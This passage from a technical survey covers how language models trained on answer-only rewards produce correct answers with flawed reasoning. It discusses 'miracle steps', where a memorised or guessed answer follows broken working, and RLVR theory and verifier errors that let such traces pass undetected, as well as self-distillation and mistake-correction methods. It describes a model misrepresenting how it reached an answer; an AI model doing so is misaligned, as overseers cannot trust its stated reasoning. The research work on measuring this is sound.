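Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers from the Gemma model and ten from a Qwen model. They judged four of the Gemma traces and two of the Qwen traces to be fundamentally flawed. Samples that small show only that such traces aren't rare. Ye and colleagues had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers.

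The most detailed figures come from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one with a reward for correct answers and one with a reward for sound reasoning. Annotators with advanced training in mathematics then assessed 859 solutions that had correct answers, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two versions together, their labels give these rates:

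| Benchmark | Solutions with correct answers | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

The rate is much lower on MATH500 than on the three sets of competition problems. The rates in the table also depend heavily on the judge. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that human annotators called flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 that they accepted. The annotators therefore disagreed with it on about a quarter of the solutions it flagged, and on MATH500 it flagged twice as many as they did. If Claude was similarly strict, the true figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be below 26%.

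The rate of flawed reasoning among traces with correct answers doesn't show whether the answer check helped, because that also depends on the rate among all the model's traces, including those with wrong answers. If 26% of the traces with correct answers are flawed, there are about 2.8 sound traces for each flawed one. If half of all traces were sound, the check nearly tripled the ratio of sound to flawed traces. If 80% were sound, the ratio started at 4 to 1 and the check lowered it.

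### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues also sorted the flaws in solutions from the model they had trained on correct answers alone. They sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini drafted a list of recurring flaws, and the annotators revised it as they classified the solutions. One solution can contain several kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Why the answer is still right | Count |
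|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | The solution is *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes | The result, 1/4, happens to be correct | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule | The rule is true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | The model may have had the answer already | 21 |
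| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | The triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding *x* = −5 when *x* is 5 | The question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |

These errors differ in seriousness. Many teachers would take off a mark for dividing by *x* without comment but still say that the student understood the problem, which nobody would say of a student who crossed out the sixes.

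The kinds of flaw probably also differ in β. Crossing out digits almost never gives the right answer, so an answer check should remove most traces that contain it. Skipping a precondition, assuming a figure is symmetrical or trusting a pattern often gives the right answer on competition problems, which tend to have neat answers. Those three kinds account for 73 of the 131 flaws. Mang and colleagues did not measure β for each kind, but a model trained against an answer check would probably keep these three habits.

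In one example of a miracle step, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line writes the correct answer, *x* = 73. To find out where such answers come from, the researchers had the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was on the list for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

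So the model could often reach the answer without the trace. Mang and colleagues think that it had memorised many of the answers in pretraining, but they describe the link as a correlation and don't rule out other shortcuts. One of their examples suggests that the model may have guessed instead. In this AIME problem, the task is to count the starting numbers up to 2024 for which a player can win a game, and the answer is 809. The model's list includes 1012, 675, 506 and 809, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and two fifths of 2024. A model could produce that list by trying simple fractions of 2024, without having seen the problem before. The distinction makes little difference for training, because the answer check rewards a correct answer whether the model remembered it or guessed it.

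Finally, the researchers gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt each at 32 problems, and human annotators judged the solutions. Of the correct answers, 4 of 29 from GPT-5 had flawed reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. This shows that larger and better models also reach right answers through wrong reasoning, but the rates are not typical. The researchers had picked problems that the small Qwen model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning, so each problem was known to have a wrong route to the right answer. Some of the annotators' objections were also about fine points. In a geometry problem about four points on a line, every model failed because it did not consider the other orders in which the points could lie. And o4-mini wrote so little that the annotators sometimes found it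 hard to tell whether it had reasoned badly or left steps out.

### The case that answer rewards favour valid reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check gives the reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, under two assumptions, GRPO makes valid traces more likely even though it rewards only the answer.

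A trace's advantage is its reward after GRPO has adjusted it for the rest of the group. In a large group, the average reward is α*p* + β(1 − *p*). A valid trace earns α on average and an invalid one earns β. Subtracting the group's average from each and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

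If α is greater than β, valid traces have a positive advantage on average and invalid ones a negative advantage, so training favours the valid ones. With *p* = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the two averages are 0.70 and −0.70. If β rises to 0.9 and the other values stay the same, both averages are zero.

This result holds only on average. In the same example, an invalid trace that reaches the right answer has an advantage of 0.90, the same as a valid trace that does. The average for invalid traces is negative only because those with wrong answers get −1.11 each and outnumber those with right answers by four to one. Training makes an invalid trace with the right answer less likely only if the model generalises to it from the failures. The model may well do that if all the invalid traces are guesses, but there is less reason to expect it if the successful one uses a shortcut that the others don't.

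The proof assumes that groups are large and contain both right and wrong answers. It also assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They justify this second assumption by the amount of text models have learned from, but acknowledge that it can fail. A model may have learned a wrong bias in pretraining that still leads to the right answer, and training would then reinforce it. They also expect β to fall during training, but the shortcut example above suggests that it could rise.

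Their experiments address a puzzle about Pass@K. Earlier work had found that a model trained by RLVR beats its base model, the version before that training, on a single attempt, but that the base model catches up and sometimes overtakes it when both get many attempts. That suggested that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were lucky, so they defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If *D* of *G* sampled traces meet that standard, then

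$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that *K* traces picked at random from the *G* include none of the *D* good ones. Suppose a model tries the baker problem ten times, gets 14 six times and reasons validly in three of those. Its Pass@2 is 87% and its CoT-Pass@2 is 53%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The base model caught up with it by Pass@K, as usual, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to *K* = 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, perhaps because the base model could already solve most of the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained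 model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers in freer forms.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and checked traces along the way. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning began to rise within the first few steps and kept rising. Nearly all of this evidence depends on a model's judgment. There were too many traces for people to read, so DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, checked each one three times. The researchers reported results for traces that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three, and the gap on AIME appeared under each rule. If the judge missed a flaw 5% of the time and the checks were independent, a flawed trace would pass all three only once in 8,000 cases, but a model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again.

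Mistakes of this sort probably don't explain the gap, since the base model wrote more flawed traces and so would have benefited more from a lenient judge. An overly strict judge is a bigger concern. The judge is instructed to count missing steps as errors, so it might reject a brief but sound solution from the base model and accept the same argument when the trained model spells it out. Gemini's record on MATH500 shows how common such rejections can be. Wen and colleagues read some traces themselves, but they concentrated on base-model solutions that were in fact flawed. In one, the model wrongly decides that a rhombus must be a square, puts its centre in the wrong place and still arrives at the correct answer, 480. Such cases confirm that the judge catches real errors, but they don't show how often it rejects sound solutions.

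### What would reconcile the two findings

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the share of valid traces can rise while many traces remain flawed. Mang and colleagues' small model, trained on correct answers alone, found the right answer to about 58% of the AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts. Gemini accepted the reasoning behind at least one correct answer on only 26.7% of the problems. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues, who measured whether training improved the reasoning, not whether it made all of it sound.

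After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO cannot remove these remaining flaws, because a problem provides no training signal when every attempt at it earns the same reward.

Researchers still disagree about β, the probability that an invalid trace reaches the right answer. Ye and colleagues start from nearly the same algebra as Wen and colleagues but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that valid traces always reach the right answer (α = 1), so the expected reward is *p* + β(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a trace is valid. They warn that the second term lets a model earn more reward without reasoning better. But if β is constant and below 1, the reward can rise only if *p* does, so their warning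 applies only if invalid traces become more likely to reach the right answer during training. Wen and colleagues' theorem holds only while invalid traces are less likely to reach it than valid ones.

How often wrong reasoning passes a check on the answer could easily vary with the kind of problem. Wen and colleagues found their clearest gains on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and is hard to guess. Jang and colleagues saw reasoning get worse on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right.

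In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, and took two measurements before and after training. They first measured how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace off at successive points and checking whether the model's answer changed. They then measured how much the trace contained by removing the answer from it and testing whether another model, given the trace with and without the question, reached the same answer. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

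The first measure bears directly on α and β, though neither one measures validity. If a model gives the same answer whatever its trace contains, then on any one problem a valid trace and an invalid one are equally likely to end in the right answer. α then equals β, and the reward does not favor valid reasoning. The researchers found signs of this on the tasks where both measures ended up low. The model did about as well or better on those tasks when they trained it to answer without a trace. So answer rewards should improve reasoning on problems that the model can solve only by working through the steps, and do little for its reasoning on other problems. This would explain most of the results on both sides, though nobody has yet tested it by measuring α and β directly.

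Developers can't tell from the reward which situation they are in. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a check that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of responses early in training and 80% later, while the accepted errors grow from 6% of all responses to 32%. The reward rises while the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%. The paper proves that the full log of problems, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted response had been correct, so no analysis of the log alone can detect the errors. The proof also works with "valid" in place of "correct" if every valid trace passes the check.

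This limit doesn't apply to someone who understands the problem and reads the traces, because they know things that aren't in the log. To settle the disagreement, such readers would have to label traces that reached wrong answers as well as those that reached right ones, separately for each type of problem, before and after training. Those labels would give *p*, α and β directly. Most existing studies label only the traces that passed the check.

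## Writing traces for hard problems with the answer in view

In STaR's loop, the model stops improving once it solves no new training problems, because the answer check discards every failed attempt. GRPO also provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt at it fails.

Zelikman and colleagues gave the model a second try at the problems it missed, a step they called rationalization. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write a trace in the usual style. In a multiple-choice question about where grapes go just before checkout, for example, they wrote "CORRECT" next to the option "grocery cart". If the trace ended in the right answer, they removed the hint and trained the model on the trace along with those written without hints.

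The answer check is much less effective in this pass because a model with the answer in its prompt can copy it onto the end of almost any argument. An invalid trace therefore passes nearly as often as a valid one (β approaches α, in the terms of the last section), and filtering barely changes the share of valid traces. Addition is a partial exception. The model writes out digits and carries column by column, and wrong working often led to a wrong sum even with the answer in the prompt.

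Hints helped most on addition. With them, one round of training raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of one length at a time. On CommonsenseQA, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, reached after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, which is weak evidence either way about whether hints help. Hinted traces covered only 0.5% of the training problems (about 37), and the run with hints lasted ten more rounds. GPT-J apparently could not write reasoning that led to most of the answers, even when it was shown them.

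These scores don't show that the hinted traces were sound. When Zelikman and colleagues read CommonsenseQA traces with correct answers, they found some familiar fallacies. In one, the model says that the answer must have the property named in the question, says that its chosen option has that property, and concludes that the option is correct. They did not measure whether hints made such arguments more common.

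### What changes when the model can see the answer

A hinted trace comes from p(*r* | *x*, *a*), but the trained model has to work from p(*r* | *x*), without seeing the answer. In theory this need not matter, because p(*r* | *x*, *a*) is the distribution ReST-EM aims for, which is the model's own traces restricted to those with the right answer. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would write the same traces that pass an answer check, in the same proportions. Showing it the answer would only reduce the sampling needed to find a correct trace, which might otherwise take a thousand attempts.

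Real language models continue a prompt in a way that resembles their training data, rather than applying Bayes' rule to it. In that data, people who already know an answer tend to explain it without the false starts. Suppose the task is to find the positive solution of *x*³ − 2*x*² − 29*x* − 42 = 0. With the answer in view, a model can write "Try *x* = 7. Then 343 − 98 − 203 − 42 = 0, so *x* = 7." The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the problem suggests trying 7 first. A model trained on many such answer-conditioned traces may learn to name one number with confidence, a habit that works only when the answer is known. On a new equation, it will usually name the wrong number.

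### Three measures of dependence on the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how strongly a trace depends on an answer the model was shown while writing it. The researchers took 10,000 user queries from the chatbot comparison site LMArena and paired each with a strong model's response. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then wrote a trace leading to each response. The "answer" in this study is a whole reply, often several sentences long.

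Their simplest measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace. It excludes common words and words already in the query, and gives rarer words more weight.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer. It uses entropy, *H*, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more alternatives. For a trace of *T* tokens, the measure is the average drop in entropy:

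$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In the equation example, a model without the answer might spread its probability over a dozen numbers just before the first "7". Given the answer, it would put nearly all its probability on "7", so the entropy at that token would be much lower.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished trace reveals the answer. If the model needs 2 bits per token to predict the answer from the query alone and 0.5 bits with the trace added, the trace has removed three quarters of the uncertainty and scores 0.75. This measure suits open-ended replies better than mathematics, because any valid derivation makes a numerical answer almost certain and would score close to 1, as would a trace that states the answer in its first line.

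The obvious remedy is to tell the model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tried this, along with a more forceful version and a method of their own that starts from an outline. Lower scores mean less dependence, and the scores here are rescaled to make the methods comparable:

| How the model wrote its traces | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
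|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the trace but increased the trace's dependence on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. A plausible explanation is that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away, but this rests on the entropy scores, not on an examination of the model's internal computation.

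### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' own method, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, has the model follow an outline instead of telling it what to avoid. The model first writes the outline, giving each entry one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out results ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full trace from the outline. The answer can still leak because it stays visible throughout, and models sometimes put results into the outline or left out the labels. Peng and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a large model to write such traces more reliably.

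To see what the traces were worth as training data, they had a 235-billion-parameter model write traces for 100,000 LMArena queries and trained smaller models on them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard (open-ended requests), MultiChallenge (conversations of several turns) and AIME 2025:

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 70.0 |
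| Plain request | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told forcefully to hide the answer | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The outlines helped on all three, and they also seem to have made the traces better arguments. Two judge models, which saw only the query and the trace, rated 500 traces on whether the derivation could stand on its own. One judge's average rose from 3.58 for plain traces to 4.11 with an outline and 4.41 with the fine-tuned writer, and the other judge ranked the three kinds of trace in the same order. These ratings reflect the judges' overall impressions and don't verify each step.

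The fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 is harder to interpret because long training on chat queries could lower a model's AIME score by itself, and Peng and colleagues note that the training data contained little competition mathematics. They argue that traces written with the answer in view teach a confident, linear style that collapses on unfamiliar problems, but their AIME comparison includes no model trained on the same queries with traces written without the answer. They did make that kind of comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 queries. Models trained on ordinary traces scored 45.2, on the best of three ordinary traces 46.7, on plain answer-conditioned traces 44.0, and on outlined answer-conditioned traces 48.2. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the ArenaHard score by only one to three points, and adding the outline more than made up for it.

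### Eight hundred correct traces

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison for mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and picked 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered each problem under four conditions. In the condition that gave it the most information, the prompt contained a complete correct solution, including the long thinking passage before the final write-up.

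As a rough measure of expressed doubt, the researchers counted ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct answers | Average tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its thinking passage | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
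| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model saw only the final write-up, it wrote almost as much as it did unaided, and with nearly as much hesitation. The hesitation mostly disappeared when the model had a full line of reasoning to follow.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its unaided traces, and separately on 800 traces it had written with the full solution in view. Every trace in both sets had a correct answer.

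| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Trained on unaided traces | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on solution-guided traces | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

False positives are an unlikely cause of such a large drop. The paper prints one pair of traces, for a problem about placing eight rooks on a 9 × 9 chessboard so that none attacks another and all stand on the same colour. Both traces reach 40,320 by the same grouping of squares and the same multiplications. The unaided one also includes several approaches that are never used, and it ends with the question of whether a total equal to 8! is a coincidence. The guided one has no such digressions. A filter that checked every step could reasonably accept both.

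The guided traces were also about six times shorter, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of losing doubt. A model that learns to write short traces has fewer tokens to reason with. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and set the advantage of each of the ten words to −0.5 or lower wherever it appeared, even in a correct solution, so that training always discouraged it. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though less than it did after training with a solution in view. Losing these words is therefore one cause of the damage, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the doubt from that of the extra working that tends to follow a "wait".

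In a companion paper, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, removed the doubt without showing the model any answer. They told each of five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 traces with correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them. Every model then solved fewer of the 30 problems in AIME 2024:

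| Model | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

The smallest drops are only two problems each, but the largest model's fall from 24 to 13 is harder to put down to chance.

Most doubts that models express are unnecessary. Across four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the corrections that began with an unprompted suspicion came where the trace had actually gone wrong. The justified doubts still matter, because many errors produce no visible contradiction to prompt the model to check.

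### A teacher with the solution in its prompt

The traces in that fine-tuning experiment came from a fixed dataset. A newer family of methods, on-policy self-distillation, uses the solution without having the model write a guided trace at all. It works like the on-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4, except that the teacher is a copy of the student with the solution *c* in its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its own unaided attempt *y* towards the teacher's:

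$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The mismatch remains because the teacher's probabilities depend on a solution that the student will never have.

Kim and colleagues found that student and teacher disagreed most on words that express doubt. The divergence was about twice the average at "Wait" and nearly seven times at one form of "Hmm". *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) describes the same pattern and proposes reversing the update, so that training pushes the student away from the teacher.

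Kim and colleagues used a method of this kind, called SDPO, to train models on DAPO, the large set of mathematics problems also used in the work on majority votes. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with the full solution lowered it by about 40%. Leaving the thinking passage out of the teacher's prompt made the drop smaller, but the model still finished below its starting accuracy. AIME accuracy also fell by 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and by 12% for Qwen3-8B.

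Qwen3 models can also run with their thinking mode off, which skips the long exploratory passage. Qwen3-8B expresses little doubt to begin with in this mode, and SDPO did much less harm. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 and fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024.

Two adjustments failed to fix the problem. Updating the teacher during training made it worse, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible did little. In separate samples, a similar instruction raised doubt words from 8.8 to only 31.4 per response, and AIME accuracy still fell substantially.

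In one printed example, the task is to count the ways to fill a 2 × 3 grid with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model correctly worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9 and that those in the top row must sum to 8. But it then ignored the top-row condition, counted ten choices for each column and multiplied them to get 1,000. It checked only the example given in the problem, which fits both conditions. The GRPO-trained model used both conditions, tested several cases and gave the correct answer, 45. This pair of solutions was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

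### Domains where self-distillation helped

Earlier work found that SDPO beat GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming, with much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how narrow those tasks were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, split at random between training and testing. The programming set has 131 problems, which were used for both training and testing.

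The results of training Qwen3-8B on different numbers of DAPO problems fit this explanation. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME and MATH500, which contain different problems from the training set, SDPO did worst when trained on the fewest problems.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the earlier experiments with cleanly separated training and test problems. After 200 training steps, GRPO had raised three models' accuracy on unseen programming problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO had lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9. Training with SDPO on biology, chemistry, materials science or physics improved performance on other questions from the same domain, but training on tool use lowered tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to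 53.5%. In chemistry, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. However, the model's average accuracy in the other domains fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO. SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains for four of the five training domains.

Some versions of self-distillation have raised mathematics scores too, by pairing a teacher in thinking mode with a student that has it turned off. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, asked whether showing the teacher the solution contributed to those gains. On problems that a Qwen3-4B teacher had failed in twelve attempts, putting the solution in the prompt raised its accuracy from 1% to 64%. Across three model sizes, though, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half contained a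 self-contained derivation. When given partial traces that contained an error, the teacher identified at most about a quarter of them as wrong, even with the solution to compare against.

They then trained students with teachers that had never seen the solutions. After 100 steps, these students outscored those whose teachers had seen them by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The gain seems to have come from the teacher's thinking mode. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) put a full solution, a bare answer or the solution to an unrelated problem in the teacher's prompt. One reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every case.

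### The case for self-explanations

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, are much more favourable to showing a model the answer. They argue that a good training trace for a hard problem needs two properties. It must be reasonably probable under the current model, or training on it will do little to improve the model's own attempts. It must also make the correct answer more likely than the model's usual trace does. An expert's solution has the second property but often lacks the first, while the model's own failed attempt has only the first. A trace that the model writes with the final answer in view, which they call a self-explanation, can have both.

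They added self-explanations to GRPO as an extra fine-tuning term, so that the model imitated them while it continued to learn from unaided attempts. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the gains were largest on the two hardest of the five levels of the MATH test set:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved at level 4 | Solved at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 128 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 39% | 2% |
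| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 76% | 23% |

The last model solved more of the hardest problems in four attempts than the original did in 128. At least by the count of correct answers, it therefore did more than become more reliable on problems the original could sometimes solve. Self-explanations also outperformed expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

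Zhou and colleagues also prove that self-explanations lead to the right answer at least as often, on average, as unaided traces. Suppose half of a model's traces give it a 90% chance of answering correctly and the other half a 10% chance. Unaided, it is right 50% of the time. Conditioning on the right answer makes the better traces nine times as common as the worse ones, which raises the average to 82%. But the proof assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt follows Bayes' rule, which real models may not do. The proof also doesn't show that the steps in a trace are valid. The evidence on validity comes from GPT-4o, which usually judged that the self-explanations had more correct steps than the model's unaided traces.

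### What separates the cases

The starting models differed in how much they already checked their work. Kim and colleagues mostly trained reasoning models that did so at length, and having the solution in view removed most of this checking. GPT-J and the 3-billion-parameter models in ExPO had no such habit to lose. To simplify 9!/8!, the expert solution in ExPO cancels the factors in one line, while the self-explanation defines a factorial, notes that 9! = 9 × 8! and then divides. Seeing the answer led that model to show more working. The mild effect of SDPO on Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off fits the same explanation.

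What the model sees also matters. STaR and ExPO supply only a final answer, so the model has to work out the reasoning itself. The worst results came from complete solutions with their thinking included, which the model could condense. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) addresses a similar concern by giving the teacher a description of the problem's structure instead of the solution.

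ExPO also rewards unaided attempts throughout training. If the model picks up a habit that works only with the answer in view, its unaided attempts start to fail, and GRPO then trains the model away from that habit. Zhou and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of the self-explanations over time for the same reason. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of guided traces lacks this correction, and so does SDPO, which replaces the reward with the teacher's probabilities.

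*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much the choice of guided traces can matter. In a synthetic task, the hard problems required four difficult decisions, and the reference reasoning was wrong for three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. GRPO alone stayed at 0.0% on these problems. Training directly on the reference reached 12.8%, because the model also learned the errors. The paper's method reached 99.5% by using a guided response only if it was correct and better than the unguided ones, with an average of about seven accepted responses per run. Without that condition, the method did about as badly as direct training. The condition would be weaker on a real problem with the final answer in the prompt, since the model could then reach the answer despite a wrong step.

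In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) never show the model the reference answer. They sample 64 attempts at each question, have the model assess them, and use the reference answers only to separate right attempts from wrong ones and to discard mistaken assessments. They then join several attempts and assessments into one trace that ends in a correct attempt. After fine-tuning on these traces, the models are less accurate than with some other methods, but after reinforcement learning they do better on harder versions of the training task. The traces keep the checking and retrying that a visible solution tends to remove.

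## Training on mistakes and their corrections

SkillFactory's training traces contain failed attempts that an ordinary answer check would filter out. Other methods build the whole training example around a mistake to try to teach the model to recover from its own mistakes.

The baker from the earlier example fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 10, which leaves 14. If a model writes "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 16", developers can turn this mistake into training data in several ways.

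In a *paired correction*, the prompt contains the problem and the wrong solution. The target is a critique and a corrected solution, such as "The first step is wrong, because 3 × 8 is 24. 24 − 10 = 14." Usually a stronger model finds the error and writes the correction. The loss covers only the target, so the model is not trained to write the "26" in the wrong solution.

*Error-and-retry data* puts the mistake and the repair into a single trace: "3 × 8 = 26. No, 3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 14." A program can assemble such a trace, or a model that has a correct solution to work from. Here the wrong step is part of the target, so plain fine-tuning also makes "26" more likely. Developers can prevent this with a mask, *m*, which is 0 for the wrong tokens and 1 for the rest:

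$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The masked tokens remain in the context, so the model still learns how to continue after "26".

In a *second attempt after feedback*, the model answers 16, receives feedback and tries again. If the feedback is only that 16 is wrong, the model has to find and correct the error itself. Fine-tuning on the second attempt alone leaves the wrong tokens out of the loss, while reinforcement learning can reward or penalise both attempts.

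### Corrections from a stronger model

An, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of paired corrections in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the incorrect step, explain it and rewrite the solution from there. They kept the corrections that ended in the right answer, which gave 12,523 pairs for GSM8K, and mixed these with about 32,000 ordinary traces. They also graded 50 corrections by hand. In four of them, GPT-4 had missed the wrong step or explained it unreasonably, and checking the final answer doesn't test for either fault.

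Adding the corrections to the training data raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.4% to 83.5%, and LLaMA-2-7B's from 52.6% to 54.1%. All five models improved on all five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points.

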